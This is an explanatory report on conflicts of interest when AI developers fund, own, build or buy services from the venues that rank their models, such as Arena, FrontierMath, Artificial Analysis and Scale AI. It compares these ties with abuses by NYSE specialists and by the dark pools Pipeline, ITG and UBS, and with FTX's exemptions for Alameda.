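# Conflicts of interest when AI developers run or fund the venues that rank their models

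## Who pays for, owns and runs the rankings of AI models?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for places in published rankings. Nonprofits, start-ups and, in a few cases, the developers themselves produce these rankings. Producing one takes money, computing time and access to new models, all of which the developers can supply. A developer may therefore have funded or helped design a ranking that includes its own models, or invested in the organization that produces it.

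A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark scores or votes. An arena is a leaderboard based on users' votes between two anonymous model answers. The best known belongs to Arena, a company formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) traces the company to a 2023 research project at the University of California, Berkeley. "Ranking venue" here means any organisation that runs a benchmark, leaderboard or arena, and "ranked developer" means a company whose models appear in the ranking.

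### From an answer or a vote to a rank

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, consists of 338 mathematics problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the procedure. The model may reason and run code, using up to one million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It then submits a short program that returns its answer. The model's score is the share of problems it answers correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong, and models are ranked by score.

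Calculating a score is simple, but it depends on many earlier decisions that people can get wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and dropped 12 more after finding errors in 42% of the set. The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Anthropic reported 65% for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark, while Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings. One weaker model scored 15% on that benchmark, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it did not write its answers in the required format.

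Some leaderboards combine several tests, so someone has to choose how much each one counts. The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests, according to its *AI Model Evaluations*. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a set of 1,000 exam questions called HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the total, and a language model checks whether each free-text answer matches the correct one.

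An arena has no answer key. A visitor to Arena types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes from this anonymous mode count towards the official ranking, and that the company converts them into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method gives every AI model a positive number, its strength *s*, and assumes that

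P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three votes in four. If B beats C three times in four, C has strength 1/3, and the formula predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten, even if no visitor has compared the two. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, and the ranking lists the models in order of strength. A win over a strong opponent is therefore better evidence that a model is strong than a win over a weak one. The venue makes choices here too, such as which models to pair and how often.

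Buyers use the rankings to pick a model, and Artificial Analysis offers its review of 2025 as a guide to "product, engineering and investment decisions". Artificial Analysis' *The benchmark of AI* lists Bloomberg, the *Financial Times*, J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve among those that have publicly cited the company's work. The list also includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, whose models the company ranks. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that billions of dollars of investment were being judged on Arena's scores.

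Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, said in an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that whatever people measure becomes a target for the labs. He gave the example of competition mathematics, where models had become exceptionally good without improving equally at everything else. He also recalled that Google gave its own model 32 worked examples for every topic on a general-knowledge test because it wanted a higher score than OpenAI's GPT-4. Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself for that reason.

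### A tie is not proof of bias

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives a judge a reason to favour one side, whether or not the judge does so. A magistrate who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict before the trial begins, even if every ruling turns out to be fair.

A contract, a share purchase or a list of donors is enough to establish a tie between a developer and a venue that ranks its models. Showing bias requires results, such as a model doing markedly better at that venue than on comparable tasks elsewhere, with no innocent explanation for the gap.

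Google's Game Arena is a platform on which AI models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf against each other. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, launched it with Kaggle, a data-science site that Google bought in 2017 (Virtualization Review, *Google's Kaggle Game Arena*, 2025). In February 2026, Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the platform "independent" in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* and reported that two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led both the chess and the Werewolf rankings. Google owns both the organisations that launched the platform and the models that led these rankings, so "independent" overstates the platform's separation from Google. The result is still weak evidence of favouritism, because Google's models may simply have been the best players. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* also describes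 two safeguards: the software that connects the models to the games is open for inspection, and every model plays every other model many times.

A developer's tie to a benchmark can do harm even without causing bias, because outsiders have more trouble telling whether the scores are accurate. OpenAI is the only AI company with access to FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI has acknowledged that this "has diminished confidence" in OpenAI's scores, which may still be accurate.

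### Six ties between developers and venues

A developer can have six kinds of ties that matter for AI rankings. It may fund the benchmark, build it, own part of the venue, buy services from the venue, have private access to questions or test runs, or supply the automated judge. The same developer can have several of these ties at once.

Funding gives a venue a reason to keep its sponsor happy, especially if the venue hopes for another grant. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, takes donations from AI companies. Its *Contribute to Open AI Progress* listed Google at $100,000 in March 2026, and the nonprofit had earlier welcomed five AI labs as sponsors of the third test in the series. Developers can also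 support a venue by letting it run their models for free. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and how risky they are, accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them.

A developer that builds a benchmark decides what counts as good performance, and it does so knowing its own models' strengths. Independent companies also use developers' benchmarks in their rankings. Artificial Analysis now lists FrontierCode 2.0, which was created by Cognition, a seller of AI coding agents, among its evaluations. It also adapted OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents and slides, as GDPval-AA. A reader who sees only Artificial Analysis's name on the ranking may not realise that a developer chose the tasks.

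Ownership is the closest tie, since the developer then shares in the venue's success. Besides Google's purchase of Kaggle, the main case is Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers and also runs leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta paid around $15 billion for 49% of Scale, Axios reported in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The shares carry no vote, which limits Meta's formal control, but Scale's chief executive left to join Meta's AI effort.

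A venue that sells to developers depends for income on companies it may have to rank low. Arena sells evaluations to model labs and other businesses, and these sales had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Artificial Analysis sells private benchmarking to AI companies and reports to corporate buyers, although Hill-Smith says that "no one pays to be on the website". Scale AI has a more complicated conflict because it both curates data for developers and evaluates their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of private leaderboards, points to this double role. A firm in that position could, even unintentionally, sell a customer training material that resembles the firm's own test.

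Private access can mean seeing a benchmark's questions or testing a model privately. OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it commissioned and can read them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI keeps back. In private testing, a ranking venue runs an unreleased model under a code name and shows the result only to its developer. A developer can test several variants of a model before choosing which to release. Arena adds a score to its public leaderboard only if the model meets both the developer's own criteria for release and Arena's policy, so the developer has a say in which results the public sees. This practice became the centre of a dispute between Arena and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena replied, in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that it had always published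 results only for publicly available models.

It is hard to avoid giving developers some access to test questions, because most leading models run on their developers' own computers and a venue has to send its questions there. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but still labels the questions it sends them "semi-private" because some may leak over time. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) describes the company's stricter rule that, by default, a model can enter only if its developer has not had a model tested on those questions before. Scale greys out the exceptions on the leaderboard.

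The automated judge is the least visible of the six. Computers cannot mark an essay or a slide deck against a simple key, so venues often use a language model as the grader. That model may prefer work that resembles its own. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis was using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade GDPval-AA, so a Google model was marking work by Google's competitors on tasks that OpenAI had devised. According to Latent Space's account of the method, extensive tests had found no preference by the judge for its own work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to newer graders in August, scores rose slightly and the order of the models stayed largely the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence comes from one change of graders at one venue.

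### Who stands behind eight rankings

The table describes the situation in late 2026 and gives a date for any older information. The last column covers only ties to companies that develop AI models.

| Ranking | Who runs it | Who pays | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Arena, a company | Enterprises, model labs and other developers that buy evaluations; venture investors | Buy services; test unreleased models privately |
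| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, a nonprofit | OpenAI, for the core problems; some grants | OpenAI funded it, owns the problems it commissioned and has private access |
| Epoch AI's benchmarking hub | Epoch AI | Mainly philanthropic grants and donations | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned work from Epoch |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, a company | Subscribers, private benchmarking clients and named backers | Buy services; Google supplied a judge (January 2026) |
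| Scale AI's leaderboards | Scale AI, a company | Scale AI (2024) | Meta owns 49% (June 2025); developers buy data and evaluation tools |
| Game Arena | Kaggle, with Google DeepMind | Not stated | Google owns the venue and helped to build the benchmark |
| ARC-AGI | ARC Prize, a nonprofit | Individuals, foundations and AI labs | Labs fund it, in cash or computing credits |
| METR's evaluations | METR, a nonprofit | Donors; a small contract with the European AI Office | Developers give free tokens and model access |

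None of the eight venues is free of ties to developers, and cost is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which contributed technical expertise as well as money. Artificial Analysis spent only hundreds of dollars on tests when it began, but its costs have since grown enormously, partly because it repeats each test until the margin of error on its index is about one point. ARC Prize caps a single run at $10,000 and says it cannot afford to test every model. A venue that refused all help from developers would need rich donors or would have to test far fewer models.

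Philanthropic money can supply some of that independence. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a general grant of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, including an audit of the FrontierMath benchmark's data for OpenAI and an evaluation of a Google DeepMind mathematics system on that benchmark. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which the page does not name, so it has a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

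ARC Prize has unusually detailed rules against influence. Its policy gives sponsors no special say in the development of its benchmarks, and staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about testing it. Yet in March 2026 ARC Prize was telling potential donors that some of them might join advisory groups on the criteria for future benchmarks, and that significant contributors might be invited to join the board. This is hard to reconcile with the policy unless AI labs are excluded from those roles, and neither the policy nor the appeal to donors says that they are.

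METR has the strictest policy on money. Its *Why donate?* rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR still depends on free tokens and access, which a developer could in principle withdraw after an unwelcome report.

Scale AI discloses less. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) presents the company's renamed research arm and notes that leading labs cite its benchmarks when they release models, but mentions neither Meta's stake nor who now pays for the leaderboards. Scale also runs its own arena, which ranks models by blind votes (Scale Labs, *SEAL Showdown Methodology*). Hiding the models' names from voters keeps brand loyalty out of the votes, but does not address the interests of Scale, which counts them.

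### Exchanges, specialists, dark pools and affiliates

Stock markets met a version of this problem long before AI companies did, and a few of their terms are needed for the comparison.

A stock exchange is an organised market in which investors buy and sell shares under published rules. Brokers send their customers' orders, often with a limit on the price, and the exchange matches buyers with sellers, generally putting the best price first. It then publishes the prices of completed trades, which people elsewhere use to value the same shares. In the United States, exchanges also police their own members, an arrangement known as self-regulation. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises this work.

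A specialist was a firm on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange that matched customers' orders in a stock and could also trade that stock for itself. Its own trading was meant to keep the market orderly when sellers outnumbered buyers. But the firm could see orders that other traders could not, and it could profit by trading ahead of those orders. In 2008 the exchange replaced specialists with firms called designated market makers, which have somewhat different duties and privileges.

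A dark pool is a private trading venue that hides customers' orders until it has filled them. This helps a pension fund with a million shares to sell, because other traders who saw the order coming would lower their bids. The secrecy also makes it hard for customers to check how the venue treats them, so they have to rely on what the operator, often a bank or a broker, tells them about who else is trading there and on what terms.

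An affiliate is a firm under the same ownership as the venue on which it trades or is ranked. A bank's trading desk is an affiliate of the dark pool that the bank owns, and Google DeepMind is likewise an affiliate of Kaggle. Meta and Scale AI are a less clear case, because Meta's 49% non-voting stake is a large financial interest but does not give it ordinary control.

The comparison with finance is useful because in both fields a party with a stake in the outcome helps to run the venue, or learns things there that its rivals and the public do not. Finance also has a much longer record to examine. Some specialists and dark-pool operators abused their positions, and regulators with the power to demand trading records could establish what had happened. Nobody outside an AI ranking venue can currently investigate it to the same degree.

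## What went wrong when specialists and affiliates traded on their own markets?

Around 2000, every order for a stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) went to the one specialist responsible for that stock, who stood at a fixed place on the trading floor with his clerks. Large orders usually came from brokers who gathered in front of him. The more numerous small orders arrived electronically and appeared on a screen the brokers could not see. The abuses of 1999 to 2003 involved these electronic orders.

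### The specialist's two duties

A specialist's first duty was to pair customers' buy and sell orders whenever they could trade with each other, and to keep his own firm out of those trades. This was his "negative obligation".

He also had an "affirmative obligation" to trade for his firm when customers' orders did not balance. Suppose bad news brought in orders to sell 20,000 shares and orders to buy only 5,000. The specialist would buy some of the remaining shares himself, so that the price fell in small steps and customers who needed to sell could do so. His firm risked a loss, since the price might keep falling.

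The rules let a specialist trade for his firm only when this was reasonably necessary to keep the market fair and orderly, but in practice he made that judgement himself, within seconds.

### Interpositioning and trading ahead

Specialists broke the negative obligation in two main ways, according to *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), the order settling the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) case against the exchange.

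In interpositioning, the specialist puts his firm between two customers who could have traded with each other. Suppose the highest price anyone will pay for a stock (the bid) is $100.29, and the lowest price anyone will accept (the offer) is $100.30. Two customers have sent orders at the going price, one to sell 1,000 shares and the other to buy 1,000. The specialist ought to pair them at a single price. Instead, his firm buys the shares from the seller at $100.29 and sells them to the buyer at $100.30. It earns one cent a share, or $10, almost without risk, because both customers were already waiting. If the specialist had paired them, that cent would have gone to the buyer at a price of $100.29 or to the seller at $100.30.

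The gain per share was larger before January 2001, when the exchange began pricing stocks in cents. Until then, prices moved in sixteenths of a dollar, so the smallest possible gap was 6.25 cents and the same pair of trades would have earned $62.50.

Trading ahead takes one improper trade instead of two. Suppose again that a buyer and a seller, both customers, are waiting and could trade at $100.30. The specialist sells 1,000 of his own firm's shares to the buyer at that price and leaves the seller's order on the screen. The price then falls, and he matches the seller with a new buyer at $100.27. The seller has lost three cents a share, or $30, and the specialist's firm has sold at the price the seller should have received. Sometimes the price moved so far that a customer's order with a price limit never traded, and the customer cancelled it.

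The SEC found violations at all seven firms that acted as specialists in shares on the exchange, and put the harm to customers at more than $158 million between 1999 and 2003. In March 2004, the SEC and the exchange announced that five of the firms would pay $241.8 million (SEC, 2004). The other two settled in July for $5.2 million (SEC, 2004), for a total of just over $247 million. About $158 million of this was improper gains that the firms gave back, and the rest was penalties. The money went into a fund for the injured customers. None of the firms admitted or denied the findings.

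The evidence that specialists profited from improper trades is strong, but the evidence that they meant to defraud customers is mixed. The SEC brought a case against twenty specialists, fifteen of whom also faced criminal charges. A federal court acquitted one, David Finnerty, and an appeals court upheld the acquittal in 2008. In the SEC's *In the Matter of David A. Finnerty* (2009), administrative law judge Carol Fox Foelak decided the cases of eight others. She accepted the exchange's computer records as reliable evidence that the trades had happened. She found that the trades broke the exchange's rules and barred all eight men from working with brokerage firms, but she cleared them of fraud. The disputed trades made up only a small percentage of each man's trading, and the gains from them were only a small percentage of his pay.

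### How the exchange missed it

The NYSE had a department to watch specialists, and it had used software to look for trading ahead since the late 1980s. According to the SEC (2005), the software caught only a small fraction of the violations, largely because of its settings.

The surveillance system raised an alert only if the customer's order had been on the specialist's screen for at least 90 seconds, a threshold the exchange had reduced to 60 seconds by 2002. According to Foelak's decision, clerks normally recorded an electronic trade in less than five seconds. A specialist could therefore trade ahead of an order and then fill it well before the 60 seconds were up, without triggering an alert.

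To set off the alarm, the gap between bid and offer also had to be at least 6.25 cents. This was a sensible minimum while prices moved in sixteenths, but the exchange kept it for almost a year and a half after the switch to cents, and then lowered it only to five cents. Specialists who took a cent or two at a time did not set off the alarm. Until late 2002, staff had to search the trading data by hand for interpositioning, which the exchange itself regarded as an especially serious form of trading ahead.

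Even when the software raised alerts, analysts reviewed few of them. Until June 2002, they generally checked each firm on one randomly chosen day a month and had to review no more than three alerts. If that day produced no alerts, they sometimes did no review.

The exchange's internal auditors had pointed out these weaknesses. In 1996 they proposed that analysts collect a whole week of alerts before choosing a day to review. The surveillance department agreed but took six years to make the change. In 1999 the auditors warned that the 90-second delay made self-interested specialists more likely to escape notice. In 2001 and 2002 an employee tried a narrower price gap and got many more alerts, but the exchange made only small adjustments.

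From 1999 to 2002, the software produced almost 4,000 alerts, and the analysts referred about 200 of them for investigation. The surveillance staff estimated that roughly three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were likely violations. In April 1999, two firms set off hundreds of alerts, including more than 40 in a single stock, and the analysts referred none of them. At least twice, they stopped reviewing a firm for a while because the exchange had just disciplined it.

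The investigators who received the referrals did not investigate much further. In 2001 one firm explained most of 28 cases of trading ahead as "inadvertent clerical error", and the investigators accepted this without interviewing the specialist or his clerk. The SEC considered the explanation implausible because pairing two customers took only two keystrokes, while trading ahead of one took several more. Foelak found that the extra keystrokes added hardly any time, because clerks could press several keys a second. But the clerks still had to press the right keys, and it is difficult to see how they could have done that by accident so many times.

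The investigators also assumed that nobody would break the rules for a small sum, but a specialist could take small sums repeatedly without anyone complaining. In September 1999 they dropped a possible case of interpositioning because the customer had lost only $37, about what a price gap of a sixteenth of a dollar comes to on 600 shares. It would take more than four million trades of that size to reach $158 million.

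The exchange's own examiners found a more glaring case in August 2001. One specialist had traded ahead 94 times in one stock in a day, and 44 times in another in an hour and a half. That November they referred him to the investigators, who took no timely action.

The exchange's penalties were correspondingly light. Between 1999 and the end of 2002 it sent six letters of admonition and imposed 24 fines totaling about $17,500, or about one dollar for every $9,000 of harm that the SEC later found. It fined one firm for 28 cases of trading ahead in 1996 and cautioned it for 24 more in 1998. In 1999 the firm paid $1,000 for another 30. The staff nearly always treated such conduct as a breach of a rule that required no proof of intent. A stricter rule expressly banned trading ahead, but using it would generally have meant sending the case to the enforcement division for formal proceedings. In four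 years the investigators sent the division no cases of either abuse.

Before all this happened, the SEC had ordered the exchange to improve its supervision of everyone on the floor, including specialists. The order was part of a June 1999 settlement over the exchange's failure to stop illegal trading by floor brokers. But the manual that the surveillance staff wrote the next year placed less emphasis on interpositioning than the previous one.

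The exchange depended on the firms it policed. In 2003 it had seven specialist firms for 2,750 listed companies, or nearly 400 companies per firm, so suspending even one firm would have been disruptive. The exchange was also pressing specialists to complete trades quickly, because rival markets without human intermediaries were competing for its business. After the scandal it barred its members from its board, which implies that their influence was a concern.

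The SEC did not find that this dependence caused the leniency, and incompetence explains some of it, since many investigators did not understand the surveillance software and wrongly believed that the analysts reviewed every alert. But it does not explain why managers left the settings almost unchanged for years after their own auditors had told them what was wrong. Tighter settings would have produced many more cases against the firms that ran the exchange's market.

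In June 2002 the exchange's own staff discovered extensive interpositioning by one specialist. The exchange then studied three months of trading in every stock and found that the practice was widespread. The SEC censured the exchange in 2005 but did not fine it, partly because the exchange had agreed to pay for outside audits.

### Pipeline's hidden affiliate

Pipeline Trading Systems opened a dark pool in September 2004 for pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions that wanted to trade large blocks of shares. When a customer placed an order, the stock's symbol turned orange on every other customer's screen. The color did not reveal the order's size or price, or whether it was to buy or sell. Pipeline accepted only orders for at least 10,000, 25,000 or 100,000 shares, depending on the stock, so that anyone probing for a hidden order had to risk a lot of money.

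New trading venues struggle to start because nobody wants to send orders where nobody else is trading. Pipeline solved this by creating its own trading firm. Under an internal memo of June 2004, the affiliate was to keep the screen active and fill a basic share of early customers' orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), the affiliate was a party to trades that accounted for 97.5% of the shares traded in the pool in the first four months, 87% in 2005, and about 80% over the whole period from the launch to the end of 2009.

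Pipeline's customers thought they were mostly trading with each other. Its founder, Fred Federspiel, kept sending them messages promising "natural" trades, which in the industry generally means trades with another investor rather than with a dealer or the venue itself. He sent some of these messages when the affiliate was taking part in 90% or more of the volume. In March 2006 Pipeline announced a record day of 26.6 million shares and credited investors finding natural trades. But trading between customers had fallen that day, and the whole increase came from the affiliate.

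The affiliate tried to guess whether an orange box meant a buyer or a seller, then traded in the same direction on other markets before filling the customer's order. If it guessed that a fund wanted to buy, it bought shares elsewhere and then sold them to the fund. One method was to place large numbers of orders and cancel them immediately to find out who was interested. In its advertising, Pipeline described the pool as "a refuge from predators and front runners" and told customers that it had no trading desk of its own.

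Pipeline also claimed that all its users were equal. The SEC listed six advantages that the affiliate had over other users:

- It knew how Pipeline judged whether a customer had received a good price.
- It received the orange signals as a stream of data that a computer could store and analyse. Pipeline refused the same connection to at least one brokerage firm because it feared that the firm would use it to exploit customers.
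- It continued to receive the upper and lower price limits for each signal in 2010, after Pipeline had stopped giving them to almost everyone else.
- It had a say in the minimum order sizes. Pipeline often kept these below its advertised levels, partly so that the affiliate would risk less money.
- It knew the exact range of a random delay, between about one and two minutes, that Pipeline had added to the signals to confuse predators. Customers knew only that there was a delay.
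- It had internal documents describing how the screen's software worked.

The first of these advantages is the most instructive for studying rankings because it concerns how quality was measured. From 2006, Pipeline judged trades mainly by comparing the price of each trade with the stock's average price from ten minutes before to ten minutes after. Suppose a fund places an order to buy when the stock costs $20.00. The affiliate starts buying elsewhere, and the price rises to $20.10 and stays there. Half an hour later, the affiliate sells to the fund at $20.10. The average price over the surrounding 20 minutes is also $20.10, so Pipeline records a fair trade, even though the fund has paid ten cents a share more than the price when it placed its order. A trader who knew about the 20-minute window could therefore score well on Pipeline's measure while giving the customer a worse price.

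How much harm this caused is uncertain. Customers did worse on the whole when they traded with the affiliate than when they traded with each other, measured against the price when they placed the order. The SEC accepted that other factors may have caused much of the difference.

Some of the affiliate's knowledge came from confidential customer records. The research director of Pipeline's parent company, who was the pool's main designer, also managed the affiliate until May 2006 and traded for it himself for most of that time. He could see who had placed an order, whether they were buying or selling, the number of shares and the price. He generally received this information only after a trade was complete, and the SEC did not accuse him of trying to exploit it. But the information could still have been useful, because a fund that had bought one block might well want another.

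Pipeline took steps to hide its connection to the affiliate. The affiliate was first called Exchange Advantage, which was close to the name of Pipeline's parent company at its founding, e-Xchange Advantage. Ten months after the launch, it became Aurora Technology Partners because the research director wanted a name that would "sound like a technology firm, consulting or software". A year later, Pipeline moved the business into another subsidiary, Milstream Strategy Group.

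On the advice of lawyers, Pipeline told most customers in their contracts that unnamed affiliates might trade in the pool, but not that an affiliate would be on the other side of four trades out of five. In 2009 it made matters worse by telling customers in writing that affiliates received no preferential treatment. It did not name the affiliate in its SEC filings until March 2010.

Some facts count in Pipeline's favour. Its managers recognised the conflict of interest and paid the affiliate's traders partly according to the prices customers received, though they judged those prices by the flawed 20-minute measure. The affiliate lost about $19.7 million on its trading from 2004 to 2006, which Pipeline regarded as a marketing expense. It made trading profits from 2008 to 2010, but these did not cover its running costs over its whole life. Pipeline benefited more from having a busy pool, which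 attracted customers and earned commissions.

In October 2011 Pipeline agreed to pay a $1 million penalty, and Federspiel and the chairman, Alfred Berkeley, agreed to pay $100,000 each, according to the SEC's *Alternative Trading System Agrees to Settle Charges* (2011). They neither admitted nor denied the findings. The charges concerned misleading statements, incomplete filings and poor protection of customers' data; owning a firm that traded in the pool was not an offence in itself.

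### A secret desk at ITG

The brokerage firm ITG had run a dark pool called POSIT since 1987 and had a reputation for acting only as an agent, not trading for itself. In April 2010 it secretly opened a trading desk called Project Omega. ITG admitted the facts that the SEC (2015) set out, so they are better established than the facts in Pipeline's case.

Until December 2010 the desk watched a live feed of the orders that other brokerage firms had given to ITG's automated trading programs. In the SEC's example of the main strategy, the desk sees that a customer wants to buy a stock that is bid at $10.00 and offered at $10.02. The desk buys shares for $10.00 on a public market. ITG's program then sends the customer's order to POSIT, where the desk sells the shares to the customer for $10.02 and earns two cents a share.

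This worked only if the customer's order was set to accept the offer price. Otherwise, the order might have traded at $10.01, halfway between bid and offer. The desk got other ITG staff to confirm that orders from the firms it traded with had this setting. It could also choose which firms to trade with in POSIT, where nobody else knew who they were trading with.

ITG's information barrier consisted of two memos in which its compliance department barred the desk from seeing customers' orders. The barrier failed because the executive who ran the desk was also in charge of POSIT and the trading programs, and he kept his access to both. The desk had its own office, but he kept working from his old one. The employee responsible for supervising the desk spent at least three-quarters of his time on his previous job, helping customers with the same programs. At least 140 employees, including three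 hourly interns, could see confidential information about POSIT's users.

The executive had misled the compliance department about the desk's methods, and the department learned the truth only when he admitted it in December 2010. ITG suspended the desk for less than two weeks, cut off the live feeds and let him keep running the desk. The desk could still identify POSIT's users until ITG closed it and dismissed him in July 2011.

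Project Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, including 262 million with users of POSIT, and brought in only about $2.1 million. ITG paid $20.3 million to settle, including the largest penalty against a venue of this type at the time (SEC, 2015). It paid another $12 million over separate conduct, this time without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2018). From 2010 to 2015, ITG sent out daily lists of the 100 stocks with the most orders or trades of certain kinds in POSIT, and told some high-frequency traders that the lists could help them find unfilled orders. It also divided the pool in two without telling customers, including some who had asked.

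### Favoured customers at UBS

At UBS, a bank with one of the largest dark pools in the United States, the favoured parties were customers. The SEC (2015) objected to two features that UBS had not disclosed to everyone.

UBS's pool had an order type that let a trader move ahead in the queue for a tiny sum. The pool generally filled the order with the best price first and, if two orders had the same price, the earlier one. Suppose the bid for a stock is $50.00 and the offer is $50.02. With the new order type, a trader could add 10% of the two-cent gap to the bid and pay $50.002. That order would go ahead of everyone already waiting to buy at $50.00, at an extra cost of $2 on 1,000 shares. Whoever sold to that trader received the $2, so the feature helped some customers. But US rules forbid venues to accept orders priced in fractions of a cent on most stocks, to stop traders from jumping the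 queue for a trivial amount.

UBS began promoting the order type more than three months before its June 2010 launch, almost exclusively to high-frequency traders and market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a stock). When one employee suggested telling all customers, the pool's manager replied that he would rather see how it worked for two of these firms first. About eight of the roughly 35 existing users never received notice. An employee also deleted the relevant instructions from an email to a prospective user, partly because of an earlier business dispute. UBS withdrew the order type in March 2011 after SEC examiners questioned whether it was legal.

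The second feature worked against high-frequency traders and market makers. Customers who paid to use UBS's own trading programs could avoid trading with any firm that UBS had privately labelled "non-natural". There is a reasonable case for this protection, since such firms often profit at the expense of slower investors, but other customers could not use it. Some of the labelled firms did not know about the label. One employee proposed telling a firm on the list, and a colleague answered that this "raises too many questions". UBS told all its users about the feature in July 2012, more than two years after introducing it. It paid over $14.4 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2015).

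### FTX's exemptions for Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried owned most of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that bought and sold on FTX. FTX relied on Alameda to always be ready to buy and sell, much as the NYSE relied on its specialists.

FTX advertised an automatic safeguard for customers who traded with borrowed money. If a customer's losses became too large for their collateral, the system sold their positions before the debt could grow. Alameda was exempt. Its account carried the label "Allow Negative" in FTX's code, which let it withdraw assets even when its balance was below zero, and it could borrow up to $65 billion. Both companies accepted these findings, which a court set out in the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar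 contracts.

The CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) alleges that Alameda also had a speed advantage. Its orders bypassed parts of FTX's system and arrived several milliseconds before those of comparable customers, a long time in automated trading. They also skipped the check that a customer could pay. The court's later findings do not cover this point, so it remains an allegation.

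In August 2022 Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, told an interviewer that an information barrier kept her firm from receiving customer information or special treatment from FTX. In fact, the two companies shared offices, key staff and access to each other's systems. FTX went bankrupt that November, after customers asked for deposits that Alameda had spent. A court later ordered the companies to pay $8.7 billion in restitution. FTX is an extreme case, because most of the damage came from the use of customers' money rather than from faster trades. But it shows how much a venue can give an affiliate through a few exceptions in its code that no outsider can see.

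### Three patterns

Regulators chose which cases to bring, so we can't infer from them how many venues with similar ties behaved well. The specialists are the exception, because all seven firms settled. The cases have three features in common: a double role, an information advantage and a supervisor that depended on those it supervised.

The double role was often useful. Specialists bought when nobody else would, and Pipeline's affiliate filled orders that might otherwise have waited. Problems arose when the person with the conflict also decided where one role ended and the other began. At Pipeline and ITG, having a separate company or office made little difference while the same executive was involved in both businesses. UBS fits this pattern less well because it was not accused of trading against its users. It ran a pool that promised to prioritize orders by price and time, but it also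 sold programs that let their users bypass that rule. Google has a comparable double role at Game Arena.

Specialists and ITG's desk had the advantage of seeing customers' orders, while Pipeline's affiliate had the advantage of knowing how the venue policed trading and judged prices. Either way, the gain on each share was tiny and the customer was unlikely to notice it. The seller in the interpositioning example receives $100.29, exactly the published bid, so nothing on the account statement looks wrong. Only someone with a record of all the orders can see that a buyer was waiting. Similarly, a reader of an AI leaderboard can't tell from a published score whether the developer tested other variants in private.

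The supervisors' dependence on those they supervised is harder to prove than the other two patterns because no regulator established it as a motive, but it is consistent with what the venues did. Pipeline suspended a customer about twice a year for taking advantage of others, yet never restricted the affiliate that supplied most of its volume. ITG's compliance department relied on the desk's own manager to tell it what the desk was doing. FTX wrote a strict rule about debt but exempted the trading firm its markets relied on. Arena has a similar dependence because it sells to the developers it ranks.

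## How much can private testing raise a model's place on a leaderboard?

Arena, then called LMArena, drew criticism in April 2025 for letting developers test unreleased models in private. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 such models on the site in the month before it launched Llama 4. They calculated that a developer that tested ten variants and published only the best could gain about 100 points. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and expected even that to fade. The two sides were mostly measuring different things.

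### What a point is worth

The Bradley-Terry strengths *s* that Arena estimates from votes work by multiplication. Scores are easier to compare when they work by addition, so Arena reports

score = 1000 + 400 × log10(*s*).

If A leads B by *d* points, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

If model A leads model B by 400 points, it should win ten votes for every one that B wins. A lead of 100 points should give A 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points just over 51%. Hardly any user would notice a 10-point difference, but it can move a model several places where many models have similar scores.

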